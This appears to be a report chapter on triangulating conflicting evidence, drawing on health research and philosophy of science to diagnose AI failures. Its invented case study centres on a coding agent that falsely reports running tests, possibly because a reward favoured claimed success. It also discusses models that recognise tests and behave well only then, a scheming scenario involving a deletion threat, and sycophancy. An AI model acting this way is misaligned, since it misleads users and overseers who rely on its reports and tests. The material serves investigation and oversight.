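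In *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence*, EFSA, the European Union's food safety authority, describes a study of people with a type of lymphoma. Researchers asked them about their past exposure to pesticides and compared them with the general population and with people who had other cancers. Healthy people may be worse at remembering past exposure, so the first comparison could make pesticides look more dangerous than they are. People with other cancers probably remember about as well as the lymphoma patients, but if pesticides had also caused some of those cancers, the second comparison would make pesticides look safer than they are. The two comparisons gave similar results, so neither bias can have been large.

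The lower and upper bounds on evaluation awareness described earlier form a similar pair, but they often leave a wide range for the true level.

Lawlor and colleagues also require the approaches to address the same causal question. Researchers should name the main biases of each approach, predict their direction where possible, and account for when and for how long people were exposed to the suspected cause.

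It can be hard to tell whether biases are unrelated. A trial of statins and a study of people's genes look like very different evidence about whether cholesterol causes heart disease. But some of the genetic variants act on the same biological pathway as statins. If that pathway also affected the heart in a way that didn't involve cholesterol, both studies could be wrong for the same reason. A red team and an automated evaluation that rely on the same grader have much the same problem. Lawlor and colleagues also don't count several statistical analyses of one dataset as triangulation, because all of them inherit its errors. By that standard, five AIs reading the same incomplete log count as only one source.

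When results differ, it can also help to consider which way each study's biases would push its result. Lawlor and colleagues compare three kinds of study on how much lower blood pressure reduces heart disease. Genetic studies found the largest benefit, studies that followed people over time found a smaller one, and drug trials found the smallest. The likely biases couldn't explain this order, because they would have exaggerated the benefit in the follow-up studies and trials. But the genetic differences had affected people's blood pressure for about 55 years on average, while the follow-up studies covered about 13 years and the trials less than five. After allowing for this, the results were broadly consistent. A similar explanation might apply if a test of single responses showed less flattery than logs of month-long conversations did.

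*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes triangulation mainly as something researchers plan in advance by choosing approaches that complement one another. People who investigate an AI incident usually have to use whatever evidence exists, but a company can decide beforehand which records to keep and which copies of a model to save during training.

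### Agreement, silence and dissonance

Farmer and colleagues (2006), in *Developing and Implementing a Triangulation Protocol for Qualitative Health Research*, found plenty of advice to triangulate but little on how to do it. They devised a procedure for interviews and documents from a Canadian heart health project. Other researchers have since used it to combine interviews with statistics.

*Electronic screen technology use and connection to nature in Canadian adolescents* lists six steps for comparing findings from different sources. Researchers first write down the key findings from each source. They code how well the sources agree on each finding, judge the agreement overall, and check which topics appear in only one source. They then record where they disagreed about the coding, and show the results to people with a stake in the subject. The codes go in a table with a row for each finding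 or theme and a column for each source.

Four codes describe how findings from different sources compare. Agreement means that the findings are consistent, partial agreement that they overlap but differ in some respects, and dissonance that they conflict. The fourth code, silence, is defined less consistently. *Protocol for a mixed methods process evaluation for a randomised controlled trial*, the plan for a study of osteoporosis treatment, uses it when a source provides no information relevant to a finding. *Implementation and acceptability of high efficiency particulate air filters*, a study of care homes, uses it when a finding appears in some data but not in the rest.

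The second definition covers both sources that had no chance to report a finding and sources that had the chance but didn't. Suppose staff complain that an air filter is noisy and residents don't mention it. The residents' silence means very little if nobody asked them about the filter, but if somebody asked what they disliked about it, their silence is some evidence that the noise didn't bother them. Similarly, the lack of any mention of the reward signal in an AI agent's log is no evidence either way, but if the log records every command, the absence of a test command contradicts the agent's claim to have run the tests.

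Slides from the University of Sheffield describe an adapted version with only three codes: convergence, complementarity and discrepancy. This version may suit studies in which every source covers most of the topics, but in a study of root causes it would lose important information, because most sources can't reveal most causes.

### What one team did when its findings conflicted

*Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research* (Moffatt, White and colleagues, 2006) describes a small trial in Newcastle, England. A welfare adviser visited 126 people aged 60 or over and helped them claim benefits. Participants were randomly assigned to receive this help immediately or after six months. Questionnaires on health and social life showed almost no effect. But in interviews with 25 participants, those who had received extra money described wide-ranging improvements.

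The researchers didn't use Farmer and colleagues' codes, but the codes fit their findings quite well.

| Topic | Questionnaires | Interviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | No important difference | Nobody expected money to cure existing illnesses | Agreement |
| Money problems | Small improvement after six months | Food, transport and bills much easier to afford | Partial agreement |
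| Mental health | No important difference | Less stressed and depressed about money | Dissonance |
| Independence | Not measured | Easier to pay for help and get out | Silence (questionnaires) |

The overall conflict therefore came from only some of the topics. Moffatt and colleagues took six steps to explain it. They first accepted that they had used the two methods to answer related but different questions, so neither method's results could simply confirm or refute the other's.

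Next they looked for weaknesses in each part of the study. The trial was too small to detect modest effects. At the first follow-up after their assessment, 14% of those entitled to money hadn't received any, and the others had been receiving it for only two months on average. In the third step, they checked whether the interviewees were unusual. The interviewees were slightly older and more of them had long-term illnesses, but their initial health scores were similar to everyone else's.

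The fourth step was to collect more evidence. After two years, the questionnaires and interviews still disagreed. The researchers also asked all 35 participants who had gained something, including 21 they hadn't interviewed in depth, what difference the gain had made. Their answers were similar to the original interviewees', so those interviewees were unlikely to be exceptional.

In the fifth step, the researchers checked whether the advice had worked as they expected. Interviewees had said they were already receiving benefits, and the trial data confirmed this for 75 of the 126. The advice therefore changed less for many people than the researchers had assumed. Finally, they compared what each method had measured. The questionnaires didn't cover independence, and some were poorly suited to older people. Moffatt and colleagues concluded that this mismatch was the main reason for the conflict.

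Their explanation is reasonable, but it favors the interviews over the questionnaires. The interviews relied on people's own opinions of what the money had changed, and people who have just received help may be inclined to praise it. *The clinical and cost effectiveness of a Breathlessness Intervention Service* describes a later trial that applied the same six steps to a similar conflict, where the interviews again gave the more positive picture. This could mean that questionnaires tend to miss real benefits, interviews tend to exaggerate them, or both.

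The fifth step is probably the most useful for AI. The researchers used a clue from one source to decide what to look up in the other, and found the answer in data they already had. Similarly, if a user mentions that a fault appears only after lunch, an engineer could search the logs for sessions that had been idle for an hour.

### Hospitals that compared their sources

*To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) compared sources case by case at 14 Dutch hospitals. Nurses and doctors had reviewed 5,375 patient records and found 498 adverse events, meaning injuries caused by care instead of illness, in 441 patients. The researchers then looked for the same events in staff reports, informal and formal complaints, and legal claims.

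Only 18 of the 498 events (3.6%) that reviewers found in the records appeared in any report. Nine were reported only by staff, eight only by patients or their families, and one by both. A hospital that relied on reports alone would have missed almost every injury the reviewers found. But many of the reports covered other matters, such as the way a doctor had spoken to a family.

de Feijter, de Grave and colleagues (2012), in *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals*, compared the kinds of problem that each source contained at one Dutch hospital. They used 736 staff reports and 235 complaints from one year, and 44 avoidable injuries found in the files of 744 patients who had died the following year. Because a case could involve several problems, the table gives shares of all the problems recorded in each source.

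| Problem | Staff reports | Complaints | Files of patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment or procedure | 7.7% | 20.0% | 40% |
| Diagnosis | 0.8% | 9.7% | 16% |
| Rude or inconsiderate behaviour | 0.3% | 22.2% | Not given |

A manager who read only the staff reports would think diagnosis was a very minor problem. The shares can also mislead in the other direction, because there were far more staff reports. The 40% represents about 20 treatment problems, while the 7.7% represents about 70. Each source contained only seven or eight diagnosis problems. The files covered only patients who had died, so they probably overrepresented the most dangerous kinds of error. The data were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't tell whether any problem appeared in more than one source.

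Sources that describe the same event may still disagree about its cause. In *Getting the whole story*, Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues (2021) linked 5,265 complaints to 81,077 staff reports at a large London hospital group and found 446 events in both. Patients and staff placed 87.7% of these in the same broad category, such as clinical care or management. But their explanations of why the problem occurred were conflicting in 204 cases (45.7%) and complementary in another 115 (25.8%).

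In one complementary case, a patient complained of waiting two months for a diagnosis after a scan, and staff traced the delay to nobody having alerted the specialist when the scan showed a mass. In a contested case, a patient who fell said that a nurse had refused to help him go to the toilet, whereas staff wrote that he kept walking around despite their attempts to get him back into bed. Both accounts could be true, since either the nurse's help or staying in bed might have prevented the fall. Each side may have named a real cause and left out its own part in the fall.

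These percentages need some caution. A second researcher checked a sample of the labels for problem type and harm, but Van Dael and colleagues report no such check on which explanations were contesting or complementary. The 446 events were also unusually serious, and all had led to a complaint, so explanations might conflict less often in ordinary cases.

### Estimating what both sources missed

The overlap between two sources can sometimes show how many cases both have missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. If they mark 100 fish, return them to the lake and later find 10 marked fish in a catch of 50, then about a fifth of the fish in the lake are marked, so the lake contains about 500. In general, if one source finds *n*₁ cases, another finds *n*₂ and *m* are in both, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

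This formula gives an impossible result for the Dutch hospitals. The record review found 441 patients with adverse events, 348 patients in the sample had some report, and 16 had a report about the adverse event itself. The formula gives 441 × 348 / 16, or about 9,590 patients with adverse events, but the sample contained only 5,375 records.

The main mistake is that the two lists count different things. The 348 patients had a report about anything, including rudeness. Of the 441 patients with an adverse event, 62 had a report of some kind, and using 62 as the overlap gives a total of about 2,475. That total is at least possible, but it is no more meaningful, because the calculation counts a complaint about a rude doctor as detecting a surgical injury.

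A valid calculation would count only patients whose reports described a real adverse event. There were 16 of these, plus an unknown number *k* whose adverse events the record review missed. The estimated total is then 441 × (16 + *k*) / 16, which is 441 if *k* is zero and about 1,820 if *k* is 50. Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues didn't examine the unmatched reports for adverse events, so their figures can't narrow this range much.

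The formula also assumes that appearing in one source doesn't change a case's chance of appearing in the other. That was false in London, where patients' concerns had prompted 27.6% of the staff reports on the 446 shared events. This kind of link increases the overlap, which makes the estimated total too small.

Finally, every case must be about equally easy to find in at least one of the sources. The Dutch figures allow a rough check of the last two assumptions. Of the 498 known events, staff had reported ten and patients nine, including one that both reported. The formula gives a total of 90, less than a fifth of the true number. A single shared event could easily be due to chance, but an underestimate is the error to expect if staff and patients both tend to report the most obvious injuries.

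The same error could be serious for AI. Suppose a model has 100 faults, and two red teams search for them independently. Both teams always find the 10 easiest faults, and each team has a 10% chance of finding any one of the other 90. On average, each team finds 19 faults, and they have 10.9 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 19 × 19 / 10.9, or about 33 faults. The two teams together find about 27, so a company might conclude that it had found most of the faults when it had found only about a quarter of them.

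An investigator can't match a red team's cases with user reports, because those cases never happened to a user. The investigator could instead compare the kinds of fault each source revealed, but would first have to decide when two failures count as the same fault.

### Where AI differs from a hospital

An AI company could match its sources more easily than a hospital can. If a complaint includes the conversation's identifier, an engineer can find the exact record without comparing dates and descriptions. Privacy rules may prevent this, as anonymity did in de Feijter and colleagues' study, and complaints on social media often lack an identifier.

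But AI companies have no good equivalent of the hospital record. A patient's file usually records the illness, the treatment and what happened next, so a reviewer can often judge whether the care did harm. A deployment log contains only the conversation, so if a user follows bad medical advice and falls ill a week later, the log won't show it. Reviewing logs would therefore be a weaker standard for judging the other sources than reviewing hospital records is.

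The number of cases also means something different for an AI model, because a thousand complaints about one model may have a single cause in its training, while a thousand injuries in different hospitals probably have many causes.

The biggest difference is that AI investigators can often repeat the event. Nobody can rerun the London patient's case with a more helpful nurse, but a developer can take the conversation in which an agent invented a test run, restore the missing tool result and run it a thousand times. Mathison, Moffatt and Van Dael had to explain their conflicting evidence mostly by interpretation, whereas an AI investigator can often use a conflict to choose the next experiment.

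## Combining the sources on one failure

Suppose a company releases a new version of its coding agent, and the same week users begin complaining that the agent claims to have run tests it never ran. The release changed the harness, the system prompt and the reward used in training. The case and its numbers are invented, but they show how investigators can combine conflicting evidence and use the conflict to choose an experiment.

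### From complaints to predictions

The investigators first define the failure so that they count the same thing in every source. They count a session if the agent claims in its final message that the tests passed, but the harness's command record shows no completed test run. A message that the tests "should pass" doesn't count. By this definition, 1% of sessions failed with the old version and 6% fail with the new one. The investigators compare the two versions on the same kind of work, so a root cause has to be something that differs between the versions.

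They then list possible causes in each layer before reading many transcripts, since people can miss the right explanation even with good evidence, as AuditBench's agent often did. In the harness, new software may return an empty result when a test command times out, and the model may mistake this for success. In training, the new reward may give a high score to any message that claims success. In the prompt, there is a new instruction to "finish with passing tests", which the model could read as an instruction about what to write.

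Next, for each possible cause, the investigators write down what each source should contain if that cause is right. If they waited until they had the results, they could easily invent a story to fit them.

| Source | Lost tool output | Reward for claimed success | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | Complaints start with the release | Complaints start with the release | Complaints start with the release |
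| Deployment logs | Timeouts before most false claims | No special link to timeouts | No special link to timeouts |
| Evaluation with working tools | Few false claims | Many false claims | Many, if it uses the product's prompt |
| Red team | False claims mainly when tools fail | False claims on many kinds of task | False claims on many kinds of task |
| Interpretability | Model has lost track of whether tests ran | Model represents that no tests ran | Model represents that no tests ran |

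The user reports can't help distinguish the three causes, because all three changes arrived together. The other sources could help, but they conflict. The logs contain timeouts before most of the false claims, which fits lost tool output. But the evaluation produces many false claims even though its tools always work, and the red team gets them on many kinds of task.

Health researchers would code the evaluation and the red team as in agreement, the logs as in dissonance with both, and the user reports and interpretability as silence. Those two silences are not evidence, because neither source had a chance to reveal the cause.

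### Working out the probabilities

To combine the findings, the investigators assume that exactly one of the three causes is right and that each is equally probable at the start. They estimate how likely each finding would be under each cause. Then they apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, by multiplying the estimates for each cause and dividing each product by the sum of the three products.

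| | Lost tool output | Reward for claimed success | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the log finding | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of the evaluation finding | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Chance of the red-team finding | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| All three multiplied | 0.016 | 0.098 | 0.050 |
| Probability, if the sources are independent | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Logs and evaluation multiplied | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
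| Probability, if the red team adds nothing | 25% | 44% | 31% |

Based on the logs alone, the probability that lost tool output caused the failure would be 67%. The other two findings reduce it to 10%, but only if the sources are independent given the cause. This means that once the investigators assume a particular cause, learning the evaluation's result doesn't change how likely they think the red team's result is.

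That fails if both sources use the same grader. Suppose the grader wrongly treats "the tests should pass" as a claim that they did pass. It would then overcount false claims in both the evaluation and the red team's results. In the extreme case, the red team only repeats the evaluation's error and adds no information, which gives the last row of the table. The probability of the reward explanation is probably between the results of the two calculations, 44% and 60%.

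The estimates are also uncertain. If the probability of the evaluation finding given lost tool output were 0.3 instead of 0.1, because the evaluation's tools sometimes fail too, lost tool output would become the leading explanation at 50% and the reward explanation would fall to 29%. These figures again leave out the red team. The estimates are not yet reliable enough to justify retraining a model.

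### Choosing the experiment

The investigators could repair the tool, clarify the instructions or retrain the model without the new reward. They can't go back to the old model because it doesn't work with the new tools. They decide in advance to count the failure as persisting if its rate stays above 3% in 1,000 reruns. They also assume that removing the true cause would end the failure 90% of the time, and that removing anything else would leave it in place 90% of the time.

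The best experiment is the one most likely to lead investigators to the right cause, assuming they choose the most probable cause after seeing the result. The table starts from the cautious figures of 25%, 44% and 31%.

| Experiment | Chance of then choosing the right cause |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Repair the tool | 62% |
| Clarify the instructions | 68% |
| Retrain without the reward | 68% |
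| Repair the tool and, separately, clarify the instructions | 84% |

Clarifying the instructions is as informative as retraining because either experiment separates the two leading explanations. Clarifying them takes minutes instead of weeks. Running the red team again with the same grader would leave the figure at 44%.

The investigators therefore do the two cheap experiments, and the failure persists in both.

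| | Lost tool output | Reward for claimed success | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiments | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Failure persists with the tool repaired | 4% | 56% | 40% |
| It also persists with clear instructions | 6% | 87.5% | 7% |

The experiments matter more than the earlier disagreements. Before the experiments, someone who treated all three sources as independent would have favoured a different cause from someone who used 0.3 for the evaluation. Now both would favour the reward as the cause, with probabilities of 93% and 79% respectively.

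If the investigators had instead retrained the model without the reward and seen the failure stop, the probability of the reward explanation would also have risen to 87.5%. But retraining would have tested the reward directly, whereas the two experiments they ran only ruled out other listed causes. If the release had also included new training data that nobody had listed, neither experiment would have ruled it out. The 87.5% is a share of the listed causes only, so it doesn't indicate whether the list is complete.

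The company can protect its users before it is certain of the cause. A routine that compares the agent's final message with the record of commands would catch this failure whichever cause is right. The reward would remain, though, and might encourage other false claims that the routine doesn't check, such as saying that a bug is fixed.

### When several causes act together

The calculation assumed a single cause, but lost tool output and the reward could both be at work, each able to produce false claims by itself. This explanation fits the logs as well as lost tool output does (0.8) and the evaluation as well as the reward does (0.7). It also predicts that the failure will persist in both experiments. Even if the investigators had initially thought it only a quarter as likely as each single cause, it would now be as likely as the reward alone, at 47% each.

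The probability that the reward is involved has therefore risen to 93%, and the probability that the tool is involved has risen from 6% to about 50%. The logs and the evaluation may have pointed to different causes because both causes were real. When good sources conflict, investigators should consider a combination of causes before deciding that one source is wrong.

To test a combination of causes, they have to remove the causes separately and together. If the company trained a copy of the model without the reward, the failure rates might look like this.

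| | With the new reward | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tool | 6% | 4% |
| Repaired tool | 5% | 0.5% |

Repairing only the tool lowers the rate by one percentage point, and removing only the reward lowers it by two. Doing both lowers it by 5.5 points, because either cause alone was enough to produce some of the failures. When a failure needs several conditions at once, the separate effects instead add up to more than the combined effect. In Google DeepMind's budget scenario, for example, removing either the Comet passage or the threat of deletion eliminated most of the scheming. In both cases, there is no single correct way to divide the failure among its causes. The company can still report the rate for every combination, although the number of combinations doubles with each added cause.

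The table also shows that the earlier rule misses the tool's contribution, because it treats a failure whose rate drops from 6% to 5% as persisting. The investigators would need about 8,000 runs of each version, not 1,000, to detect so small a change reliably. Sorting the cases can take less work when the causes affect different sessions, as some of the faults in Claude Code did.

### Whether agreement confirms a diagnosis

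The agreement between the evaluation and the red team could have been strong evidence or none. Philosophers of science call a result robust if several different methods produce it, and they have long debated how much evidence such agreement provides.

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* sets out William Wimsatt's argument for combining sources. If each of *n* methods gives a misleading result with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the probability that all of them give misleading results is *p*^*n*. Three methods that each give a misleading result one time in five would all do so together less than 1% of the time.

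Schupbach accepts that agreement can confirm a claim but thinks Wimsatt's condition is too strict, because scientists often learn from methods that share most of their possible errors. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. He saw the same motion with pollen from other plants, which ruled out the peculiar shape of the first grains as the explanation. He then saw it with powdered minerals, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. These experiments were very similar, and a fault in the way he suspended the particles could have affected all of them. They were still useful because each could rule out an explanation that the previous ones had not.

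On this account, a new method adds support if the favoured explanation strongly predicts agreement and a surviving rival strongly predicts disagreement. The amount of support depends on how plausible the rival was. In the agent's case, lost tool output had a probability of 25%, and ruling it out completely would raise the probability of the reward explanation from 44% to 58%. The actual experiment wasn't perfectly reliable, so it raised that probability to 56%. The rivals don't have to be incompatible. Timeouts and the reward could both be at work, but if timeouts would fully explain the false claims, those claims give no further reason to suspect the reward until an experiment rules out timeouts.

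In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, Stegenga (2009) objects that different kinds of evidence usually conflict. Clinicians believed that influenza spread mainly by contact, because outbreaks rarely covered long distances. Other scientists suspected that it also spread through the air, citing mathematical models and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane. Health authorities had to decide which masks to buy, and advice to look for agreement couldn't help them. Stegenga calls robustness "worse than useless" in such cases, because having several kinds of evidence created the problem. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) uses examples from clinical research to reply that robustness still has a role when findings conflict.

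Stegenga also complains that scientists lack a systematic way to combine different kinds of evidence. The calculation for the coding agent is systematic, but it depends on numbers the investigators had to guess, and changing one number changed the leading cause. His objection is therefore strong until somebody can run an experiment. An engineer can do that by repairing a tool and rerunning a session, but the influenza researchers had few ethical ways to experiment.

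Even sources that really do agree can mislead if they share a step. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, describe the mesosome, a structure that biologists of the 1950s and 1960s believed they had found inside bacteria. They saw it with several techniques, but the evidence relied on a shared way of preparing the samples, and most scientists now think the preparation created it. A conclusion that rests on a shared step can still be true, however. In 1944, six kinds of evidence suggested that genes were made of DNA. Critics reasonably objected that all six depended on the same purified substance, which might have contained protein, but the conclusion was right.

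Evidence can also mislead when investigators assess each item separately. In one of Stegenga and Menon's invented examples, half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla. Of these suspects, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% for each trait among the other suspects. Learning that the killer has either trait therefore points to La Jolla. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability that the killer is from La Jolla from 50% to 33%. A team that scored each source separately and added up the scores would wrongly favor La Jolla.

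Robert Hudson is more sceptical about agreement in general. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his book *Seeing Things* as a challenge to the importance of this kind of reasoning. Stegenga and Menon report Hudson's argument that biologists gave up the mesosome mainly because they came to trust one method more than the others, not because different methods agreed. If he is right, an AI company could learn more from one well-checked grader than from three doubtful ones. But it would need other evidence to check that grader against, so it would still have to compare some sources.

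Bovens and Hartmann show in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that a second, independent source can provide weaker evidence than using the first one again. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a grader is perfectly reliable, and that otherwise it flags sessions at random, 10% of the time. In their model, two flags from this grader on the same session multiply the odds of a real failure by about 44, while one flag each from two such independent graders multiplies them by only about 28. A grader that flags at random would rarely flag the same session twice, so the repetition is evidence that the grader works. In general, the independent source is better only if the chance that a source is unreliable, times the chance that an unreliable source gives a negative result, is below one half. In this example, the product is 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, so using the same grader again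 is better.

Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, reject the assumption that an unreliable source's errors are independent from one report to the next. If the unreliable grader always makes the same mistake, its second flag adds nothing. The odds then rise only by the factor of about 5 from its first flag, so two independent graders are clearly better. Repeated mistakes seem closer to how AI graders fail, since a grader that misreads a phrase will probably misread it again.

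But varying the question can still weaken the case for a hypothesis. In one of Claveau and Grenier's examples, a source with a 75% chance of being reliable confirms one prediction of a hypothesis, raising the hypothesis's probability from 50% to 79%. The same source then confirms a different prediction, and the probability falls to 67%. Each prediction would come true only a third of the time even if the hypothesis were right, so two confirmations from the same source start to suggest that the source is biased. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the preference for varied evidence is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

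Osimani and Landes compare such models in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* and find that the value of varied evidence depends on how sources go wrong. Before relying on agreement, a team should therefore ask what would make each source wrong, and whether the others would then be wrong too. The results from the repaired tool do better on this test than the red team's results, because a timeout could not have caused the failures that continued after the repair.

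### Blind spots that several sources share

Some weaknesses affect so many sources that adding another ordinary source doesn't help. Each has a remedy, but none of the remedies is free.

| Blind spot | Sources most affected | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader labels everything | Evaluations, red teaming, monitoring of logs | People relabel a sample from each source | Skilled reading time |
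| The model recognises tests | Evaluations, red teaming, audits | Replay real conversations, or weaken the signs of a test inside the model | Privacy risks, or side effects of steering |
| Nobody notices the harm | User reports, logs, evaluations | Follow people and organisations over time | Months of delay |
| The developer controls access | Everything outsiders study | Independent investigators with direct access | Security risks and loss of confidentiality |

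People checking the shared grader should work without seeing its labels, since they might otherwise repeat its mistakes. Reading 200 flagged sessions from the evaluation and 200 from the red team, at ten minutes each, would take about 67 hours. That sample would be enough to estimate the share of flags that are false in each source to within about seven percentage points. The readers would also need some unflagged sessions to find failures the grader missed.

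Tests can prove only so much about a model that recognises them, however many are run. Kaur argues that if the model adopts a single strategy whenever it detects a test, the tests together reveal nothing beyond that strategy. For example, suppose an unsafe model has an 80% chance of recognising a whole series of tests and behaving perfectly throughout. The series will then be clean at least 80% of the time, so a clean result can raise the odds that a model is safe by a factor of at most 1.25, and adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't raise that limit.

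The same problem could spoil the experiments on the coding agent. If the agent recognised the reruns as tests and reported honestly, the failure would disappear after every repair, and each repair would look like the solution. The investigators should rerun the unrepaired system first. If its failure rate is far below the 6% in real use, they haven't reproduced the failure and can't learn its cause from those reruns.

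Other harms do not show up in any session. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's immediate output from its second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using it. Programmers who trust the agent might gradually stop running tests themselves, and the resulting bugs might appear months later in software that nobody connects with the agent. The paper recommends field testing in ordinary use and consulting the people a system is likely to affect. A company could give the agent to some teams but not others and compare their bugs after six months, though it might have replaced the model by then.

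Outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to release. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about advanced models and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None gave enough information to judge how far the trials depended on one another. Publishing these figures would take very little effort, since developers already have them. Independent access takes more effort, and it helps only if its terms cover the question being investigated. The terms of METR's visit to OpenAI, for instance, did not cover training.

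### Conflicting evidence in a system card

Developers already have to combine sources when they decide whether to release a model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use, and a system card is a developer's published account of a model and its tests. Both usually address whether a model is safe enough, which can be easier to determine than why it fails. A company might reasonably release the coding agent with a routine that blocks false test reports, without knowing whether the tool or the reward caused them.

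Anthropic handled one conflict between findings well in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved well on the main test, but this result was hard to trust because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. Anthropic used steering experiments to test whether recognising the test explained the good behaviour, rather than giving more weight to one finding. A comparison with random features eliminated the rival explanation that any strong disturbance would have the same effect. Schupbach recommends this kind of variation.

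These experiments gave weaker combined evidence than the same number of independent experiments would have, because the original test and the experiments with steering and random features all used the same 100 prompts. Any flaw in those prompts could have affected every result. Anthropic's separate tests on research sabotage and financial crimes reduced this dependence. Anthropic concluded that recognition was only part of the explanation. A test by an outside team, with different prompts and a different grader, could have checked that conclusion better than another experiment on the same prompts.

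Kaur suggests checking safety cases more formally by calculating a limit on how far each source's results could shift the odds. A safety case would be unsound if its stated confidence exceeded what its sources could jointly support. Kaur doubts that this would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

Even reported numbers can be hard to combine with other evidence. In the card for Claude 2, an older model, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a harmful response. But Kaur points out that Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of these were harmful. Readers therefore couldn't calculate the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users experience, or combine it properly with a rate from deployment logs.

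A formal limit also wouldn't have helped with GPT-4o, where favourable ratings conflicted with expert testers' vague sense that something was off. Nobody could have assigned a reliable likelihood to that sense. But OpenAI could have asked what the testers would notice if the model had become too flattering, and tested for flattery before the release.
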